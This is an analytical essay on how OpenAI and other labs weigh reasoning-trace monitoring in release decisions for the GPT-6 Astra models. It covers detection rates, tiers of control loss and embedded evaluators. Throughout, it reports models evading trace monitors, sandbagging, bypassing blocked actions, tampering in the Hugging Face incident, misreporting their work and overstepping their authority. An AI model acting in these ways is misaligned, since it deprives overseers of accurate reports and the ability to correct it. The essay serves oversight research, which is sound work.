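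### What OpenAI's frameworks require before a release

The main document is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025. It tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Before releasing a model that reaches the "High" level in any area, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it also needs such safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the process.

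OpenAI put sandbagging and undermining safeguards outside the three tracked areas, in a separate group of research topics for which it was still developing tests. Reading traces matters most for these behaviors, but an ability to hide them does not by itself trigger the requirements for a High or Critical model. Trace evidence is used indirectly, when the advisory group considers whether monitoring is a good enough safeguard for a tracked danger. This happened with Astra, which reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and therefore needed protection against harmful hacking, whether a user asked for it or the model did it unprompted.

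In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach. Traces have an explicit role in the new framework, which sorts models into three tiers by the risk that people will lose control of them. A second-tier model matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including trace monitoring. A third-tier model outperforms the best experts at most complex work, and people who monitor it and its trace can no longer reliably tell whether it is evading their control.

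"Rule out" concerns the value of a clean trace, but OpenAI doesn't define "reliably" with a number and calls these tiers exploratory.

A number would help because two reviewers could agree on Astra's results and still put it in different tiers. When told to, Astra could hide sandbagging from a monitor with access only to its trace, which points to the second tier. But it rarely got sabotage past a monitor with access to everything.

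OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that it had. If OpenAI applied the same caution to monitoring, weak evidence from clean traces would count against a release. The company also has to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. For a release that relies on trace monitoring, an obvious condition is a fall in the detection rate.

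OpenAI uses the same document as its framework under California's frontier AI law and as the public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The summary therefore addresses traces through tiers that name trace monitoring but set no required rate for it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the process around these documents. A model needs a safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how the model will behave, it relies most on containment and monitoring. The model's alignment and the controls around it become more important as it gains access to more systems.

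That shift makes the quality of the evidence more important at each step. A misleadingly clean trace from a sealed research environment can do little harm, because the sandbox still limits what the model can reach. If the same trace helps to justify giving the model access to customers' computers, there are fewer safeguards to keep a mistaken judgment from causing damage.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind had committed to

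*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares the three companies' commitments at the time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reached an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council would review and approve a response plan.

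Neither commitment mentions traces or a detection rate, but they lead to different uses of trace evidence. Meeting an alert threshold requires evidence that something has happened, which a confirmed flag can provide. An affirmative case has to show that the risk is low, so clean traces are useful only if there is also evidence that misbehavior would have shown up in them. Anthropic has warned that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, which makes such a case harder to establish.

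METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three developers' policies, all of which included conditions for halting development and deployment if protections were not good enough. A company can apply such a condition consistently only if it has decided what counts as good enough, which for trace monitoring means measuring a rate and setting a minimum for it.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

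On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats a full safety case as a goal and acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover use by staff or release to the public.

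Training and monitoring practices affect how much release evidence is worth. OpenAI recommends never showing a model's reasoning to automated graders, so that training doesn't reward traces for looking good. It also recommends storing transcripts where nobody can alter them, and running a live monitor that catches as much as possible and can pause a run automatically. If a developer did all this, training would be less likely to make its traces misleading, and it would have an intact record to check them against.

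OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels of recognition that would block further progress. But developers mostly measure recognition by reading traces. Suppose two models both recognise 60% of tests, but the first writes this down two-thirds of the time and the second one-sixth of the time. Their measured rates would be 40% and 10%. With a limit of 20%, the first model would fail and the second would pass, although they recognise tests equally often. Such a limit is therefore safer when combined with a minimum for how much of its reasoning a model reveals.

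According to thezvi's outline, OpenAI also wants written dissents before a run, worst-case stress tests, and approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. A written dissent could be especially valuable for trace evidence, because someone would have to explain how the model could have misbehaved without the monitor detecting it.

The blogger's main complaint is that OpenAI doesn't count an intention or attempt as an incident if something prevents it or the model strategically abandons it. Such an intention is often visible only in the trace, as when the Hugging Face agent withdrew its tampering script only because the trick seemed likely to backfire. Still, a rule that counted every bad idea in a trace would also penalise models that consider a harmful step and reject it on principle. The guidelines would need to distinguish strategic retreat from principled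 rejection, which requires someone to read the model's reasons for stopping.

### The case for releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, lists the drop in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. The argument for releasing the model anyway has four steps:

1. Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of whether it respects restrictions, reports its work honestly and stays within its task.
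2. In a large public release, the model's own alignment is the main protection against harm from misalignment. Monitoring gives visibility and an extra layer of protection.
3. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to, and it doesn't seem able to hide reasoning that a task requires.
4. OpenAI has extended its misalignment monitoring to all public use of Astra that involves tools.

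The first step matters most, and evidence beyond the simulation of past coding tasks supports it. The table shows several of the results OpenAI reported.

| Test | Judged mainly from | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying or bypassing an action that a second model had blocked | Actions | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | Actions | 64% | 19% |
| Following improper instructions on a planted message board | Actions | 52% | 0% |
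| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work | Outcomes | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | Outcomes | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in replayed coding tasks | Reasoning | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra also misreported its work about a quarter as often as its predecessor in coding tasks chosen to tempt it into doing so. It failed to mention a missing search tool about a tenth as often as its predecessor. OpenAI built the tests for blocked actions and warnings after Astra had finished training, so it could not have trained the model on them.

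In the office results, the size of Astra's improvement over its predecessor depended on whether the agents received the instructions about approval. With those instructions, which customers' agents receive by default, Astra's rate of harmful outcomes was a little over a third of its predecessor's. Without them, it was less than a fifth. The improvement was therefore smaller in the setting that resembles normal use.

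### How far the alignment results depend on the weakened traces

Critics can object that OpenAI justified releasing a less monitorable model by citing alignment results, some of which came from monitoring that model. The coding simulation is the clearest example. Its flags came from reading the reasoning, so the number of flags may have fallen partly because Astra's traces reveal less.

The objection doesn't apply in the same way to the tests scored on actions and outcomes. A monitor can see whether Astra retried a blocked command without knowing what it was thinking. Even without the coding simulation, the other tests in the table would still favor Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol.

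But traces also affect how much weight those other tests deserve. Good behavior in a test supports a release only if the model would behave similarly in real use, and OpenAI checked this partly by looking for reasoning about graders and monitors in Astra's traces. It found such reasoning at almost identical rates in the simulation and in real coding work, and took this as evidence that the simulation was realistic. It also tracked how often Astra's good behavior seemed to depend on such reasoning during training, because Astra might stop writing it down legibly. If that happened, both measurements would look reassuring even though the reasoning continued.

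The objection therefore most weakens OpenAI's estimate of how often Astra breaks restrictions in ordinary use. The coding simulation was the main attempt to estimate that rate, and it depends on reading traces that have become less informative. The action-based tests support the claim that Astra breaks restrictions less often than its predecessor under test conditions, but they provide little evidence about ordinary use because OpenAI designed them to provoke failures.

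Even strong evidence that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol would not be enough to show that Astra is safe to release. Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so behaving better than Sol is a modest standard. Astra is also the first OpenAI model at the Critical level for hacking, so its mistakes could do more damage. If Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol but each case did three times as much harm, the total expected harm would be 50% higher.

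The third step, about evasion on instruction, is only partly convincing. Most of the evasion results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide something, but Astra's traces were also less revealing in the standard tests, where it had no such instruction. A release argument about ordinary use has to address the standard test results first, because most users will never tell the model to evade a monitor.

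The fourth step is an improvement. The share of misbehavior that a developer catches is the share of activity it monitors multiplied by the detection rate, so monitoring all activity with a 50% detection rate catches as much as monitoring half of it with a 100% detection rate. Extending a weaker monitor to all of Astra's tool use outside the company could therefore catch more than a better monitor that covered only a little of it. But more coverage doesn't help catch behavior that leaves no sign in the text or the actions, such as well-hidden sandbagging.

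### The September 9 clarification

Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its report to explain which tests it had built after training and how the one with the planted hacking target related to the Hugging Face incident. It added that the absence of failures in these tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Readers should consider the results together with the failures that remained, the model's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring.

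The clarification makes the claim weaker but easier to defend. OpenAI now presents the results as "some evidence of generalization", meaning that good behavior may carry over to new situations. The clarification did not change the decision to release, and OpenAI did not say how much generalization the decision required.

On September 29, after the release, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. The coding simulation tested one turn at a time, so we can't assume its results apply to an agent that works continuously. When a product moves to a new setting, the argument for releasing it needs new evidence, even if the model stays the same.

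Rodriguez (2026), an outside critic of the release, said in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe and that OpenAI released it anyway. This goes somewhat further than the testers' conclusions. Apollo Research declined to draw a conclusion in either direction from its short set of tests. UK AISI found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra actually evaded monitors and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

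The criticism is still partly fair, because OpenAI published these reservations but did not explain how they affected the decision. If an outside test is uninformative, it should not change the developer's estimate of how likely a problem is. The developer then has to justify the release with its own evidence, and should say so plainly.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it described its work to users. The model did not always report its actions accurately. It also proceeded without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools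 when that might be unsafe.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model gave up less often than its predecessor before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while also getting it to push through obstacles. Training that rewards persistence could plausibly also make a model more likely to overstep its limits, but OpenAI was still looking for the cause.

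None of the public accounts mentions reasoning traces as a reason for OpenAI's decision to scrap the GPT-6.1 Astra launch. They describe the model's problems without naming the tests. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI didn't identify. Traces may still have contributed to the decision, since OpenAI's monitors read them and its coding simulation flags deception, among other categories.

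OpenAI could have found both problems without reasoning traces. An evaluator can check whether a model misreported its work by comparing its final message with the record of its actions, and whether it exceeded its authority by comparing those actions with what the user allowed. A trace could show whether the model knew its report was false, but a false report misleads a customer who relies on it even if the model didn't know.

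A developer also needs to know less about the monitor to withhold a model than to release one. Suppose the developer will accept serious overreach in at most 1% of tasks, and confirmed cases appear in 3% of a large sample. If the monitor missed some, the true rate is higher, so the developer can withhold the model without knowing what share of cases the monitor catches. If confirmed cases appear in only 0.5% of tasks, the decision depends on that share. If the monitor catches 80% of cases, the true rate is about 0.6% and the model passes, but if it catches 25%, the true rate is 2% and the model fails.

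OpenAI's two decisions in September fit this pattern. It withheld a model that visibly misbehaved more than its predecessor, and released one that visibly misbehaved less but was harder to monitor. Both decisions may have been right. But a company that always decided this way would gradually favor models whose misbehavior is hard to see, unless it also had a minimum standard for monitoring.

### "Beyond a limit"

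In its report on Astra, OpenAI promised something like a minimum standard for monitoring, writing that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behavior generalises. It added that monitoring need not rely on traces alone and could also use readings of a model's internal activity, confessions by the model, or a combination of methods. It promised to share more in the following months.

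OpenAI does not appear to have published a limit by early December 2026, though two proposals in November moved in that direction. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should agree on limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to trace monitors, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. On November 30, OpenAI proposed that the first industry-wide threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. It suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

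Perplexity is a practical warning sign because developers can measure it without interpreting a trace, and because OpenAI's research suggests that models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki published log-perplexity figures for OpenAI's models of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for models that showed transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. He expects more new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

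Developers can use a perplexity figure only to decide when to stop and check. To know what result would allow them to continue, they also need a detection rate for particular behaviors, a false-alarm rate, and a description of the monitor. They could use Pachocki's figures to set the stopping point, but his milestone doesn't yet have a number.

OpenAI's promise also leaves open what baseline the company will use to measure any further loss. If it allowed each new model's detection rate to be a tenth lower than the last one's, a rate of 90% would fall to 53% after five releases, without any single drop looking dramatic. A fixed minimum would prevent this. The promise leaves open, too, what would count as a new way to demonstrate alignment. Unless OpenAI decides this in advance, it could cross the limit and then accept whatever new evidence it has.

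In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra had when OpenAI made its promise. Because OpenAI has not published a figure for the limit, nobody outside the company can tell whether this result was well within it, close to it or over it.

A limit that only one company observes may also be hard to keep. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Even so, the provision helps explain why OpenAI now wants a standard that applies to everyone.

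### What embedded evaluators can add

Outside evaluators have mostly had brief access just before a release. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces the program, which initially covers alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will assess:

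- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The last claim determines how much a clean result on the second and third claims is worth. If Apollo found no attempts in 100,000 internal runs, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 3 in 100,000 with monitors that catch 90% of attempts, but 30 in 100,000 with monitors that catch 10%. Assessing detectability separately is therefore clearly better than only counting clean runs.

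Apollo plans to publish two reports covering its methods, conclusions and the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

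The blogger welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the program gives them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. For trace evidence, the most important test of the program's access will be whether Apollo can plant misbehavior and measure how much of it OpenAI's monitors catch. This should be possible, because OpenAI has promised Apollo access to monitoring systems, model checkpoints and computing power for independent tests.

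### How to state trace evidence in a release document

OpenAI's published case for Astra meets some of the demands that Feakins and colleagues take from established safety engineering, which are to identify the hazards, control them and set an acceptable level of risk. It names hazards, describes the controls and reports unfavorable results in detail. But it mainly compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, not with a stated level of acceptable risk, and it doesn't specify how much worse monitoring could get before the argument failed. Readers can therefore check many of the individual results but can't judge whether together they show that the risk is acceptable.

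A release document could fill these gaps with one paragraph for each claim that depends on traces. The example below uses invented figures for an imaginary Model M. Its upper limits, at 95% confidence, come from the formula 3 / (*Nr*), which applies when a run of tests produces no confirmed case.

> Model M tries to switch off monitoring in fewer than 1 in 10,000 coding tasks for our staff when it writes out its reasoning and has no access to production passwords. We replayed 46,000 past tasks at the reasoning setting our staff use, and the model wrote a trace in 40,000 of them. Our monitor, which reads the reasoning and the actions, flagged 40 of these, and reviewers found all 40 harmless. In a separate test, the monitor caught 380 of 400 planted attempts by the same model (95%). Allowing for missed attempts, the upper limit is 0.8 per 10,000 tasks, or 0.9 if we exclude the 9% of traces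 that mention a possible test. In 14 of the 20 attempts the monitor missed, the trace described the change as routine maintenance. We found no attempts in the 6,000 tasks without a trace, but the monitor catches only about 60% of attempts from the actions alone, so the rate there could be as high as 8 per 10,000. We can't use these results to judge whether the model deliberately underperforms, because the monitor caught only 11 of 100 planted cases. We will suspend access and review this decision if we confirm a single attempt, if the detection rate falls below 90% in our monthly test, if more than 20% of tasks lack a trace, or if we change the model, the monitor or the model's permissions.
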